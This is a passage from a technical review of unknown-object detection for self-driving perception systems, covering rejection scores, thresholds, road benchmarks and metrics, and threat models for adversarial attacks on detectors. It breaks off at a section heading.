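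Distance scores fail when the network's features don't capture what makes an object new. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and showed it dogs. Telling cats from trucks does not require features that tell cats from dogs, and the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance. Larger networks often had useful features, but many irrelevant ones diluted them. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unknown objects, and the best directions for one set of unknowns made detection worse on others.

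For object detectors, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) recommends measuring distance at an earlier layer. The later layers are trained only to find and label known classes, so their training does not require them to preserve other information.

Reconstruction scores need a model that compresses an input and rebuilds it, trained on familiar data. The score is the negative of the rebuilding error, for example

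s(x) = −‖x − x̂‖²

where x̂ is the rebuilt input. It measures how well the patterns in the training data suffice to reproduce the input, and it needs no class labels. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) lists it as one of four main families of methods. The weakness is that an object can be new and still easy to rebuild. A plain cardboard box might be an example.

Models that estimate how probable an image is can rate unknown images as more probable than images like those in training. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) examine why in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They also prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unknowns matter, so choosing a score amounts to guessing what the vehicle will meet.

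### Whether a better classifier is also better at rejecting

Vaze and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on known classes predicts well how reliably it separates known from unknown classes. Across three methods and the standard small benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95. This may partly be because some datasets are easier for both tasks. The results within a single dataset are more convincing. Among networks in the ResNet family trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the correlation was at least 0.99. Across different architectures, it fell to 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones.

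They then improved an ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied images and other standard techniques. On TinyImageNet, the hardest of the small benchmarks, the AUROC of its softmax score rose from 57.7% to 82.7%. Switching to the maximum logit added only 0.3 points. The result was slightly better than the best reported by specialised methods, which suggests that some of the progress credited to new open-set methods came from better training.

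Later work has narrowed the finding. Wang and colleagues saw the same positive relationship on small datasets but an inverse one on large ones. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, ran a more controlled test with 56 versions of one ResNet architecture, all trained on ImageNet but by different methods. They averaged 21 scores over eight sets of unknown images. Detection improved with accuracy up to the standard model's 76.2% (correlation 0.38). Above that level the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08), so further gains in accuracy no longer predicted better detection.

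Their results also suggest one reason for the original correlation. The softmax score separated unknown images from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified known ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%. If both figures stayed fixed, raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would lift the overall AUROC by 2.3 points because fewer known images would be misclassified. A score based on feature statistics from many layers reached 89.7% in both comparisons, so this effect would not raise its overall AUROC.

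*ICONIC-444* (2026) partly supports the original finding. Reducing the training data lowered accuracy and detection together, most clearly for unknowns related to the known classes. But according to Rabinowitz and colleagues, the supposedly unknown images in the ImageNet tests that Vaze and colleagues used overlap with the known classes by more than 40%, so a model could be penalised for recognising an object correctly.

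Higher classification accuracy does not show that a model is better at rejecting unknown objects. In experiments by Krumpl and colleagues, the particular pairing of model and score explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. Vehicle developers should test rejection again whenever they retrain the model, even if the score's formula stays the same.

### The familiarity hypothesis

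Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, which is that logit scores succeed mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. On this account, an office chair gets a low maximum logit because it lacks wheel arches and headlights, while its castors and armrests contribute little. In one of their networks, about ten features exceeded a fixed activity level for images of known classes, compared with about six for unknown classes.

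To find out which features mattered, they blurred the main object in each photograph and left the background sharp. Any feature whose activity changed must have depended at least partly on the object. Across 857 images of unknown classes, features that normally respond to a known object and raise its logit accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

They also tested three predictions:

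- The maximum logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance, which does not select the features relevant to each class. On the CIFAR-10 test the AUROCs were 0.883 and 0.597.
- Hiding a known object should make it look unknown. Blurring the known objects cut the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540.
- Training on extra classes should help by producing more informative features. Adding 80 classes to the original ten raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

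*All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports results that fit the hypothesis. Unknown images were harder to detect when shrunk, which preserves their overall structure, than when cropped, which breaks it up.

The second prediction matters most for driving. A cyclist half hidden behind a parked van shows fewer familiar features and may be rejected as unknown, which is called false novelty. Dietterich and Guyer also point out the opposite danger, that a familiar object in the picture can keep the score high and hide a new one beside it. Scoring each detected object separately helps if the detector finds the new object. Dietterich and Guyer also predict that an attacker could easily raise a logit to disguise an unknown object.

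*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) accepts the hypothesis and treats it as a defect to repair, since a method that relies only on familiar features will consistently miss objects whose novelty lies elsewhere. Rabinowitz and colleagues explain the loss of information about novelty with their attenuation hypothesis: the network often does respond to unfamiliar features, but the predicted class's weights for many of them are close to zero, so the responses barely affect its logit. For one class, the top logit averaged 8.96 on known images and 8.14 on unknown ones. Their score multiplies the top logit, rescaled to between 0 and 1, by the similarity between the input and typical members of the class, using the features both before and after weighting. On the same images, this score averaged 0.65 for known and 0.37 for unknown, a much clearer gap.

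*Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) offers some support for this view. It tests image classifiers on microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, neither of which was a training class. The networks still extracted features from these images, but in less consistent patterns than for familiar classes, and classified the images under many unrelated labels.

The objection by Li and colleagues is more fundamental, because a better score cannot recover a difference that the network never learned to represent. They trained a simple classifier directly on the features of known and unknown images to estimate the best result any score using those features could achieve. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the classifier fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test. Both criticisms can be right, because current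 scores can waste some of the information in the features while the features also lack some of the information required. Lang and colleagues call the resulting error the "familiarity trap", in which the network accepts a close lookalike of a known class with high confidence.

### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set the threshold τ using only known objects. They score a validation set that the model did not train on and choose τ so that 95% of the objects score above it. If the vehicle later meets the same mix of known objects, it will reject about 5% of them. Snow, a new camera or a different city can change that share.

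The share of unknown objects the system will reject is harder to establish, because it depends on objects the developer has not seen. Bendale and Boult note that no experiment can optimise a threshold over all unknown unknowns. Rabinowitz and colleagues chose the threshold using 10,000 images from one collection as stand-ins for unknown objects, then tested it on unknown images from other sources. This is a fairer test than choosing the best threshold after seeing the results. *SmoothOperator* (2026) instead fixes the share of unknown images wrongly accepted at 5% and reports how many known images a model still accepts and labels correctly. This figure may be more relevant to a safety case, but it holds only for unknowns like those in the test.

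The two rates do not yet show how far to trust an alarm. Suppose that 1 object in 1,000 is unknown, and that the system accepts 95% of known objects and rejects 80% of unknown ones. Of 100,000 objects, 100 are unknown and 99,900 are known. The system raises 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.6% of its alarms are right. In general, the share of correct alarms is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)q)

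where π is the share of objects that are unknown, r the share of unknown objects rejected and q the share of known objects rejected. The rarity of unknown objects dominates the result. For half the alarms to be right at the same r, the system would have to reject no more than 0.08% of known objects.

Benchmark results tend not to show this problem. According to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), test sets typically contain equal numbers of familiar and novel samples, and *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (2026) still uses a balanced set. With equal numbers, 94% of the alarms from the system in the example would be correct. AUROC does not reflect this difference because it does not depend on the proportion of novel samples.

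Rejecting 80% of unknown objects is also optimistic. Li and colleagues tested 14 models at a threshold that accepted 95% of known images. With scores based on logits, the models accepted more than 60% of unknown images on average. If the system rejected only 40% of unknown objects, 40 of its 5,035 alarms, or 0.8%, would be correct.

Whether it is acceptable for only 1.6% of alarms to be correct depends on what the vehicle does in response. There are about 62 false alarms for every correct one, so responding to all of them is worthwhile only if missing an unknown object does more than 62 times as much harm as a needless response. That could be true of easing off the accelerator slightly or directing more computing power at the object. It is much less likely to be true of hard braking, which can cause a rear-end collision. A developer can also use two thresholds, with a mild response below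 the first and a stronger one below a second, lower threshold.

### What repeated frames can repair

Most objects appear in many frames, so a vehicle can wait for several alarms about the same object before it responds. Waiting would help a lot if errors in different frames were independent. The table shows the results of applying three rules to the same 100,000 objects.

| Rule | Unknown objects flagged, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
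|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in one frame | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Alarms in at least two of three frames | 90 | 724 | 11% |
| Alarms in all three frames | 51 | 12 | 80% |

The two-of-three rule improves both kinds of error. Requiring three alarms removes nearly all the false ones but misses almost half the unknown objects.

Real errors are only partly independent across frames. Repetition can correct errors that change from frame to frame, such as those due to sensor noise, a brief reflection or a passing obstruction, but not errors caused by the object itself. A cyclist with an unusual load may look unfamiliar in every frame, and an unknown vehicle that closely resembles a car may look familiar in every frame. If 1% of known objects always triggered an alarm, they would produce 999 false alarms under any of the rules. The share of correct alarms under the strictest rule would then drop from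 80% to about 5%, even if the overall false-alarm rate stayed at 5% per frame.

Later frames are more useful when they show something new, for instance because the vehicle has come closer or the cyclist has moved out from behind the van. But waiting for them takes time. At ten frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s covers 4 m in between. The tracker must also match the object across all three frames. If it starts a new track whenever the label changes, as the software in the Tempe crash in effect did, the count of alarms may also restart.

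## Measuring unknown-object detection on road scenes without an attacker

Suppose a perception system under attack accepts 70 of 100 unknown objects as known classes. If it had already accepted 60 of those 70 in the unaltered images, the attack changed only 10 of the 40 decisions it could have changed. An assessor therefore needs a baseline, a record of the system's errors on the unaltered versions of the same images at the same threshold. The baseline should list the result for each object, because an attacker who wants unknown objects accepted as known gains nothing by attacking one that the system already accepts.

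The baseline also depends on where the training images come from. Laskar, Vojir and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*, built a dataset of Indian roads, ISSU, partly to separate the effect of unfamiliar surroundings from that of unknown objects. They trained one method, RbA, on Indian roads and again on Cityscapes, a set of European street photographs with 19 labelled classes. With the threshold set to catch 95% of unknown pixels, the Indian version wrongly flagged 3.9% of known pixels and the European version 80.7%. Both versions were tested on the same images, so the difference came from the training data. An assessor who had not measured the baseline might attribute such errors to an attack.

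### How researchers make a class unknown

The simplest method is to withhold some of a labelled dataset's classes from training. *GOSS* (2022) does this with COCO-Stuff, a large set of everyday photographs with a label for nearly every pixel. The result depends on which classes the researchers withhold, so many studies repeat the test with several splits. Bunel, Guériau and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception*, consider the method unsuitable for driving, where a detector has to recognise all the common road users and a vehicle would not use one trained without buses, for example.

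The alternative is to keep every known class and add unusual objects to the test. Pasting them into street images is easy, but a pasted object often differs from its surroundings in texture and lighting. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) argue in *LARAD* that training on such images teaches models to look for odd textures, so they struggle with ordinary-looking objects in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone or a bin in the lane. A test made of pasted objects would also reward models for detecting odd textures.

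Tests with real objects can also be easy. According to Laskar and colleagues, older datasets often show empty roads or parking areas in clear daylight, with no other traffic to confuse the model. A dataset with many images can also have little variety, because many of them are neighbouring frames from the same video.

Unknown objects can also leak into training. Annotators leave parts of many training images without a class, and these "void" regions may contain objects that are later used as unknowns. Gasperini, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues (2023), in *Segmenting Known Objects and Unseen Unknowns without Prior Knowledge*, point out that earlier methods learned what an unknown object looks like from the void regions. Some researchers caused the leak by relabelling a withheld class as void while keeping its images in the training set. Gasperini and colleagues removed those images.

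Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) took similar care with a lidar dataset in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. They examined the miscellaneous "other object" class in their training data and the debris and movable objects in nuScenes, another driving dataset, and chose test objects that appeared in neither.

Missing labels cause a different problem in test images, where detecting an unlabelled unknown object counts as a false alarm. *Beyond Known Objects* relabelled one common test set and found more than four times as many unknown objects as the original labels included. Some of the false alarms in earlier results on that set were therefore probably correct detections.

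### The main road datasets

The 2016 Lost and Found dataset shows real obstacles on German streets. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) found that the dataset contains labelling mistakes and counts children and bicycles as anomalies although Cityscapes includes both, so a model could lose points for recognising a child. *Fishyscapes* (2019) relabels part of Lost and Found and adds Cityscapes images with objects overlaid on them.

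SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks and keeps its test labels private. In the anomaly track, a model must find objects anywhere in the scene that fit none of the 19 Cityscapes classes. In the obstacle track, it must find any object on the road, whether or not its class is known. Chan and colleagues added the obstacle track partly because class boundaries are unclear (a van may or may not count as a car).

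*CODA* (2022) labels objects in real driving scenes with boxes instead of pixel masks. Nekrasov and colleagues caution that some of its unusual objects, such as cones and barriers, may also occur in the training data.

| Dataset | Contents | What it scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 1,203 test images with 9 types of obstacle | Pixels on or around the road |
| Fishyscapes | 1,000 images with overlaid objects; 275 with real obstacles | Pixels |
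| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 100 images with 26 types of anomaly; 327 with 31 types of obstacle | Pixels and connected regions |
| CODA | 1,500 scenes, each with about four unusual objects | Boxes |
| STU | 70 sequences with anomalies, from a 128-beam lidar and eight cameras | Lidar points and objects |
| ISSU | 980 photographs and 1,140 video frames with anomalies | Pixels, regions and known classes |

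*DriveOSS*, the 2026 dataset described earlier, also combines cameras and lidar.

### Pixel, object and box measures

Most pixel results use average precision (AP), the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are really unknown, and recall is the share of unknown pixels that the system flags. A random score gets an AP roughly equal to the share of unknown pixels, which is about 14% in the anomaly track and 0.3% in the obstacle track, so the same AP can mean very different things on two datasets. Results usually also include FPR95, the share of known pixels wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of unknown ones.

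Both measures give a large object more weight than a small one. Suppose an image contains a fallen sofa that covers 9,900 pixels and a brick that covers 100. A model ranks every sofa pixel as more anomalous than any known pixel, and every brick pixel as less anomalous than the road. The model has missed the brick, but its AP is 99%. Its FPR95 is zero because the sofa alone supplies more than 95% of the unknown pixels.

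A larger object further away could cover as many pixels as the brick. An object's area in the image falls with the square of its distance, so a box that covers 1,600 pixels at 20 m covers 100 at 80 m. Pixel measures therefore give an object the least weight when it is far away and the vehicle has the most time to stop.

Chan and colleagues therefore also score connected regions. For each true region k, they take K, the union of all predicted regions that touch it, and compute an adjusted overlap:

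sIoU = |k ∩ K| / |(k ∪ K) \ A|

Here A is the set of pixels belonging to other true regions, so a prediction loses nothing for covering two neighbouring objects at once. A true region counts as found (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a limit τ, and otherwise as missed (FN). A predicted region is a false alarm (FP) if the share of its pixels on true objects is no more than τ. The summary score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

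With the sofa and the brick, F1 is 2/3, or 67%. The benchmark averages F1 over limits from 0.25 to 0.75.

In 2021 the best method on the obstacle track had an AP of 85.1%, but with τ at 0.5 it missed 177 of the 388 obstacles and produced 158 false regions. Those counts were favourable because the benchmark's default procedure uses the test labels, which a vehicle does not have, to choose the pixel threshold with the best balance of precision and recall.

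Pixel scores may still rank methods correctly. The supplement to *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* reports that AP and F1 rose together across methods on ISSU (R² of 0.84 and 0.86 on its two test sets), possibly because the dataset's anomalies vary so much in size. But for obstacles in the photographs, the best AP was 95.8% and the best F1 only 41.5%.

Box detectors need other measures, such as mean average recall, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how closely its boxes fit. On CODA, standard detectors trained on driving data scored no more than 12.8%. Bunel and colleagues explain that CODA can be used to measure recall but not precision, because its annotators did not label every unusual object.

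An attacker seeking false familiarity would try to raise the absolute open-set error (A-OSE), which counts the unknown objects that a detector assigns to known classes. This count is misleading on its own because a detector that outputs few boxes will make few such errors. On 5,000 CODA images, Bunel and colleagues counted 2,663 errors for an ordinary detector and 431 for ORE, a detector designed for unknown objects. But ORE found only 26% of the known objects, compared with 44% for the ordinary detector, and only 3% of the unknown ones.

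### The best results from cameras and lidar

The table gives leading results without an attacker, in per cent. For ISSU, the models trained on Indian roads.

| Test | AP | FPR95 | Method | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 95.5 | 0.04 | SAFe, September 2026 | Delić and colleagues |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 96.6 | 2.5 | LARAD, July 2026 | Mu and colleagues |
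| Fishyscapes, real obstacles | 93.6 | 0.5 | PixOOD, 2026 version | Mu and colleagues |
| ISSU video, obstacles on the road | 87.4 | 4.4 | SAFe, September 2026 | Delić and colleagues |
| ISSU video, anomalies in the whole scene | 54.2 | 19.0 | SAFe, September 2026 | Delić and colleagues |
| STU, lidar | 15.0 | 34.3 | LIDO, 2026 | Mosco and colleagues |

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) report in *SAFe* that the 2024 version of PixOOD reached an AP of only 40.6% on the Fishyscapes obstacles, so an assessor should check which version a comparison used.

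Pixel scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan leave little room for improvement, but finding separate objects is still hard. When Delić and colleagues tested SAFe on OoDIS, which adds object labels to SegmentMeIfYouCan and Fishyscapes images, SAFe's AP for whole objects ranged from 17.7% to 41.7%.

Lidar results are much weaker. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) trained the LIDO network to give points from known classes long feature vectors, so that a short vector suggests an unknown object. One part of its anomaly score is max(0, 1 − ‖f‖²/r), where f is the feature vector and r is a fixed limit. The other part measures how poorly the point matches the known classes and how uncertain the classifier is.

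LIDO raised the best AP on STU from 5.2% to 15.0%, but it still produces many false positives despite its high AUROC of 93.7%. A typical STU scan has about 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen are anomalous. At LIDO's FPR95 of 34.3%, the system would flag about 34,000 known points while detecting 95% of the anomalous ones.

The choice of object measure can also reverse a ranking. Among five earlier methods on STU, the maximum logit had the highest unknown quality (21.7%), but this measure ignores false alarms. Its panoptic quality, which penalises them, was only 1.8%. An ensemble of three networks had a lower unknown quality (14.2%) but a higher panoptic quality (8.8%). In one scan, the maximum logit was high for a chair in the road that the network had labelled "other-vehicle".

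LIDO does not score highest on every dataset. On a set of 32-beam scans with synthetic objects added, the ensemble reached an AP of 18.3% and LIDO 6.8%, although LIDO was faster, taking 38 milliseconds per scan compared with at least 287 for the ensemble. A baseline measured with one lidar may not apply to another.

### Large pretrained models and text prompts

SAFe shows what large pretrained models can add. It takes features from DINOv3, a family of image models that learned from unlabelled images, and leaves those models unchanged. Small additional networks estimate how probable the features z at each location would be for each known class y. The sum

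p(z) = Σᵧ p(z | y) P(y)

weights each class by its frequency in training, and a low p(z) suggests an unknown object. SAFe then uses SAM3, a segmentation model that accepts points or words as prompts, to divide the image into segments, and averages the anomaly score within each. Finally, it prompts SAM3 with "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky" and gives those regions the lowest anomaly score in the image.

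Pretraining clearly helps this kind of score. With the same architecture, average AP on three validation sets rose from 51.9% to 68.7% when DINOv3 pretraining replaced ordinary pretraining on labelled ImageNet photographs. The gains at the top of SegmentMeIfYouCan are much smaller. SAFe and LARAD both start from a large pretrained model. SAFe leads RbA, a 2023 method that does not, by 0.4 points on obstacles, and LARAD leads the 2024 method UNO by 0.3 points on anomalies.

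The benefit is larger on unfamiliar roads. Delić and colleagues trained SAFe on Cityscapes and tested it on obstacles in the ISSU photographs, where its AP was 93.8%, compared with 76.1% for RbA. Both methods reach 95.8% when trained on Indian roads. For anomalies anywhere in the scene, SAFe trained on Cityscapes had a worse AP than RbA (32.1% against 56.4%) but a much better FPR95 (16.9% against 80.7%).

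Text prompts have had mixed effects. On the Fishyscapes obstacles, SAFe's five prompts raised AP from 77.2% to 81.3% but worsened FPR95 from 6.7% to 11.0%. FPR95 may have worsened because SAM3 sometimes treats a small object as part of the road, which gives the object the lowest anomaly score. VL4AD, which compares image regions with written descriptions, reached an AP of 78.7% on the obstacle track, well below the leaders.

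SAFe's speed is a further obstacle. It takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics processor, and a vehicle at 20 m/s covers 154 m in that time. The SAM3 steps account for three quarters of the delay, but the vehicle would still cover 39 m in the remaining 1.9 seconds.

Open-vocabulary detectors search for objects that a user names in free text. *Identifying the Unknown* (2026), a study of robots handling objects, notes that OWLv2, a detector of this kind trained on images and text from across the web, still needs the class names when it runs and is too slow for real-time use. Another kind of detector works without prompts by matching each object against a built-in list of 4,585 tags, which is long but still a closed set.

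### What "unknown" means after pretraining

DINOv3 has very probably seen office chairs and dogs, though without labels. A chair is still unknown in the sense used here, because it is not among the 19 classes the driving system was trained on. But detecting chairs is weak evidence that the system would detect objects that were also absent from the pretraining images, such as a delivery robot introduced later. With a text-prompted detector, an object can also be unknown because nobody thought to include it in the prompt.

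Web images used for pretraining may also include the test images, because Chan and colleagues collected the anomaly track's photographs from the web and published them in 2021. Keeping the labels private does not prevent this. An assessor can reduce this uncertainty by photographing new objects and keeping the images private, and by recording whether each object's class was in the training labels, the prompts or (where the developer discloses them) the pretraining images.

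### Criteria specific to driving

Bunel and colleagues argue that general tests of object detection measure the wrong thing, since a vehicle does not need to find every object in view. They define an object of interest as one that moves by its own decisions, is an obstacle in the drivable area, or gives information about traffic rules. Under this definition, a ball is of interest when it rolls across the road but not when it is on a balcony.

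Their detector, ADOS, applies this idea by estimating what share of the area around the bottom of each box is drivable ground. It discards a possible unknown object if the share is too low. On simulated scenes, this raised the precision for unknown objects from 16% to 21%, while recall fell from 11% to 10%. The extra training on simulated images lowered the detector's mean average precision on ordinary photographs from 0.40 to 0.24.

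They also value accurate boxes over numerous ones, because they think other sensors can make up for an object that the camera misses, whereas too many false boxes would make the detector useless to the planner. This argument depends on the other sensors detecting what the camera misses, and the STU results give little reason to rely on a lidar network's anomaly score for that. Obstacle detection that needs no class labels may be a better backup, but the assessor has to test it on the same objects.

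Relevance to the vehicle's path is hard to define. ISSU's annotators labelled anomalies only on the road or within 2 m of it, because objects further away are less likely to affect the vehicle. That rule excludes a dog 5 m from the road that is about to run across. Bunel and colleagues' definition would include the dog, since it moves by its own decisions. Severity also matters, and *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) notes that anomalies in SegmentMeIfYouCan are not necessarily hazards. SegmentMeIfYouCan's obstacle track treats a stuffed toy the same as a tree stump.

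The most important omission may be distant objects. STU's annotators labelled anomalies up to 150 m away, but the evaluation stops at 50 m because the main training set has no labels beyond that. It also ignores objects with fewer than five lidar points. In the earlier braking example, a vehicle at 20 m/s needed 69 m to stop, including a two-second delay, so even a perfect STU score would not show whether the vehicle could detect an object early enough to stop.

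A baseline for driving could count each object in or near the vehicle's path once and record the distance at which the system first flags it with a usable box. For a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, the assessor could then report the share of objects the system flags from at least 69 m away and the number of false alarms per kilometre at the same detection threshold.

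## Specifying the attacker's aim, access and budget

A detector's measured robustness can depend heavily on which images the attacker alters. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) tested ATOM, a detector whose training included attacked unknown images but no attacked known ones. The ten classes of CIFAR-10 were the known classes, and the similar small photographs of CIFAR-100 were the unknowns. ATOM's AUROC was 91.4% without an attacker, 49.8% when the attacker altered the unknown images and 3.3% when the attacker altered the known ones.

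A test result therefore means little without a description of the attacker, usually called a threat model. *Quantifying the Prediction Uncertainty of Machine Learning Models for Individual Data* (2024) divides the threat model into the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For a vehicle's perception system, the assessor has to state which error the attacker wants, how much they may change and how often they may try, and what they know about the model and the object.

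### The error the attacker wants

Two aims concern the rejection score s(x) and its threshold τ:

- **False familiarity:** for an unknown object x, find a change δ no larger than ε such that s(x + δ) ≥ τ.
- **False novelty:** for a known object x, find a change δ no larger than ε such that s(x + δ) < τ.

The third aim is to make the system mistake one known class for another, such as a cyclist for a "car". The score may stay above τ throughout. The same kind of confusion occurred in the Tempe crash, without an attacker.

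Some studies attack known and unknown images in the same test, which has a larger effect than either attack alone. Suppose a known object scores 9, an unknown one scores 5, and the budget lets the attacker move any score by 3. Raising the unknown object to 8 or lowering the known one to 6 leaves the two in the right order, but doing both reverses it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe this as effectively doubling the budget, and under the combined attack ATOM's AUROC fell to 0.1%. An attacker who alters a single object on the road can make only one of the two moves, so a combined figure overstates the effect of that attack.

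An attacker can also change the rejection decision without changing the predicted label. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) describes an earlier attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that makes a system reject more of its correct answers and fewer of its wrong ones. The attack keeps the labels the same so that a user will not notice. A vehicle log that recorded labels but no scores would not show such an attack either.

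Many papers that report "adversarial robustness" for a detector, including the two described here, did not attack its score, so they don't show how it performs when an attacker does. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, separate attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, and test 16 detectors against the first kind. In such a test the attacker tries only to change the label, and the detector does well if it flags the attacked input. *TriScore* (2026) reports a better average AUROC than 15 existing methods on four large networks, also under attacks on the classifier, and states that these attacks were not adapted to the detector.

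### What the attacker can see

*Boosting Black-Box Attack with Partially Transferred Conditional Adversarial Distribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the target returns its scores, from decision-based attacks, in which it returns only a label. An attacker watching a vehicle from outside may get even weaker feedback, seeing only how it drives.

| What the attacker sees | What one attempt reveals | How this could arise with a confidential model |
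|---|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | How to change every pixel | A leak, an insider, or software extracted from a vehicle |
| All scores | How much a change helped | A test interface that returns scores |
| One label | Whether the decision changed | A screen that displays recognised objects |
| The vehicle's behaviour | Whether it braked, steered or carried on | Watching it on a road |
| Nothing | Nothing | Preparing the attack entirely on other models |

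If the developer keeps the model confidential, the last two rows are the most realistic for an outsider. However, the vehicle's behaviour is a poor guide to the model's output. A vehicle that drives past an altered office chair may have labelled it a car, missed it, or flagged it as unknown and found enough room to pass. The lidar may also have detected an obstacle regardless of the camera model's output.

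The system may also be only partly secret. Autoware publishes its detector thresholds, so an attacker would know far more about a vehicle that runs it unchanged. Even a private system may contain public parts. SAFe, for example, uses the published DINOv3 models unaltered, and an attacker who guessed that a vehicle did the same could compute gradients through those models.

Knowing the training data also helps the attacker, because it shows which objects count as unknown and makes it easier to build a similar model. An assessor can usually get more information and access than any outsider, because the developer can supply the parameters, the class list, every score and as many queries as the test needs.

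### Two other meanings of "open set"

Some papers on attacks use "open set" in a different sense from open-set recognition (OSR). Feng and colleagues call an attack "closed-set" if the attacker knows the target's training dataset and "open-set" if not. The terms describe the attacker's knowledge, so the target can be an ordinary classifier that never rejects an input as unknown. By this usage, someone who attacks an OSR system knowing all of its training data is making a closed-set attack.

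*Open Set Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) uses the term in its title for image retrieval. The system receives a photograph of, say, a pedestrian who did not appear in training, and ranks the pictures in a database by how closely their features match. The white-box attack alters the photograph to push its features towards the opposite direction, so that other pictures of the same person drop down the ranking. The system has no threshold for rejecting an input, so the attack's success does not show that an unknown object can pass as a known class. The reason for attacking features still applies to OSR, where an object from an unseen class also has no correct label to attack.

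### The size of the change and the number of attempts

The budget ε is meaningful only if the study states how it measures a change. A max-norm budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, applies to each pixel value separately. An L2 budget limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving each one by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.7. An L2 budget of 0.5 is therefore stricter than a max-norm budget of 0.031, despite the larger number.

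Image size also matters, because small changes add up over more pixels in a larger image. *RODEO* (Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues, 2025) used an ε of 8/255 for small images and 2/255 for larger ones. Its results for some earlier methods differ from the published ones, which the paper attributes to using a larger ε and attacking every test image, whereas some of the original studies attacked only the known or only the unknown images.

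Budgets like these describe an attacker who can alter the whole image slightly. Lorenz and colleagues also describe a variant of PGD that confines the changes to one region, a patch. This is closer to an attacker who can alter an object but not the road around it. *HALO* gives the example of an attacker with access to a self-driving vehicle's input feed, who makes fog look familiar, and the vehicle fails to slow down. A threat model should therefore state where the change enters the system as well as how large it may be.

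The number of attempts is a second budget. A program can send thousands of images to an online classifier, but a person who moves an object into a vehicle's path has to wait for the vehicle each time. At five minutes per attempt, 1,000 attempts would take more than 80 hours, and the light, distance and traffic would change during that time. An attack that succeeds after 10,000 queries in a laboratory could still be relevant if the attacker obtained the same software and ran it at home.

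### Raising one logit and lowering many

When the rejection score is the maximum logit, false familiarity should be easier to achieve than false novelty, because the system accepts an object if any one logit reaches the threshold and rejects it only if every logit is below it.

A linear approximation shows the difference. Close to the original image, a max-norm budget ε can change a logit by at most

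ε · Σⱼ |gⱼ|

where gⱼ is the gradient of that logit with respect to pixel value j. If ε is 0.031 and the absolute values of the gradient sum to 100, the change is about 3.1. An office chair with a maximum logit of 3 can then reach 6.1 and pass a threshold of 6. The attacker does not care which class the chair ends up in and can pick whichever logit is easiest to raise.

Now suppose a cyclist produces logits of 8 for "cyclist", 7.5 for "motorcyclist" and 2 for "car". The score has to fall by just over 2, which is less than the chair's score had to rise. The absolute values of each top logit's gradient again sum to 100. The two gradients are the same size as each other at every pixel, but they share a sign only at pixels that account for half of that total. Changing those pixels lowers both logits by 1.55, to 6.45 and 5.95. Changing the other pixels lowers one logit but raises the other by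 the same amount. The attacker can therefore bring the higher logit down only to 6.2, where the two are equal, and the system still accepts the cyclist.

The softmax score does not have quite the same protection, because an attack can shrink the top class's lead without lowering every logit. For example, if an attack changes the logits from 9, 2 and 1 to 5.5, 5.5 and 1, the top probability drops from almost 1 to 0.50, even though only one logit has fallen.

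Real networks are not linear over the whole budget, and the choice of objective also affects the result. In *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues tried several. For false familiarity they raised the maximum logit, the logarithm of the top softmax probability, or the 2-norm of the logits (the square root of the sum of their squares). For false novelty they lowered the maximum logit, the 2-norm, or

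Σᵢ exp(zᵢ)

Lowering only the largest logit may not change another that is nearly as large. Minimizing the 2-norm also lowers the other large logits, but the norm grows again once a logit becomes negative. The sum of exponentials keeps falling as logits drop below zero, so minimizing it favors negative logits. None of these objectives was best for both aims.

### When the attacker does not know what is unknown

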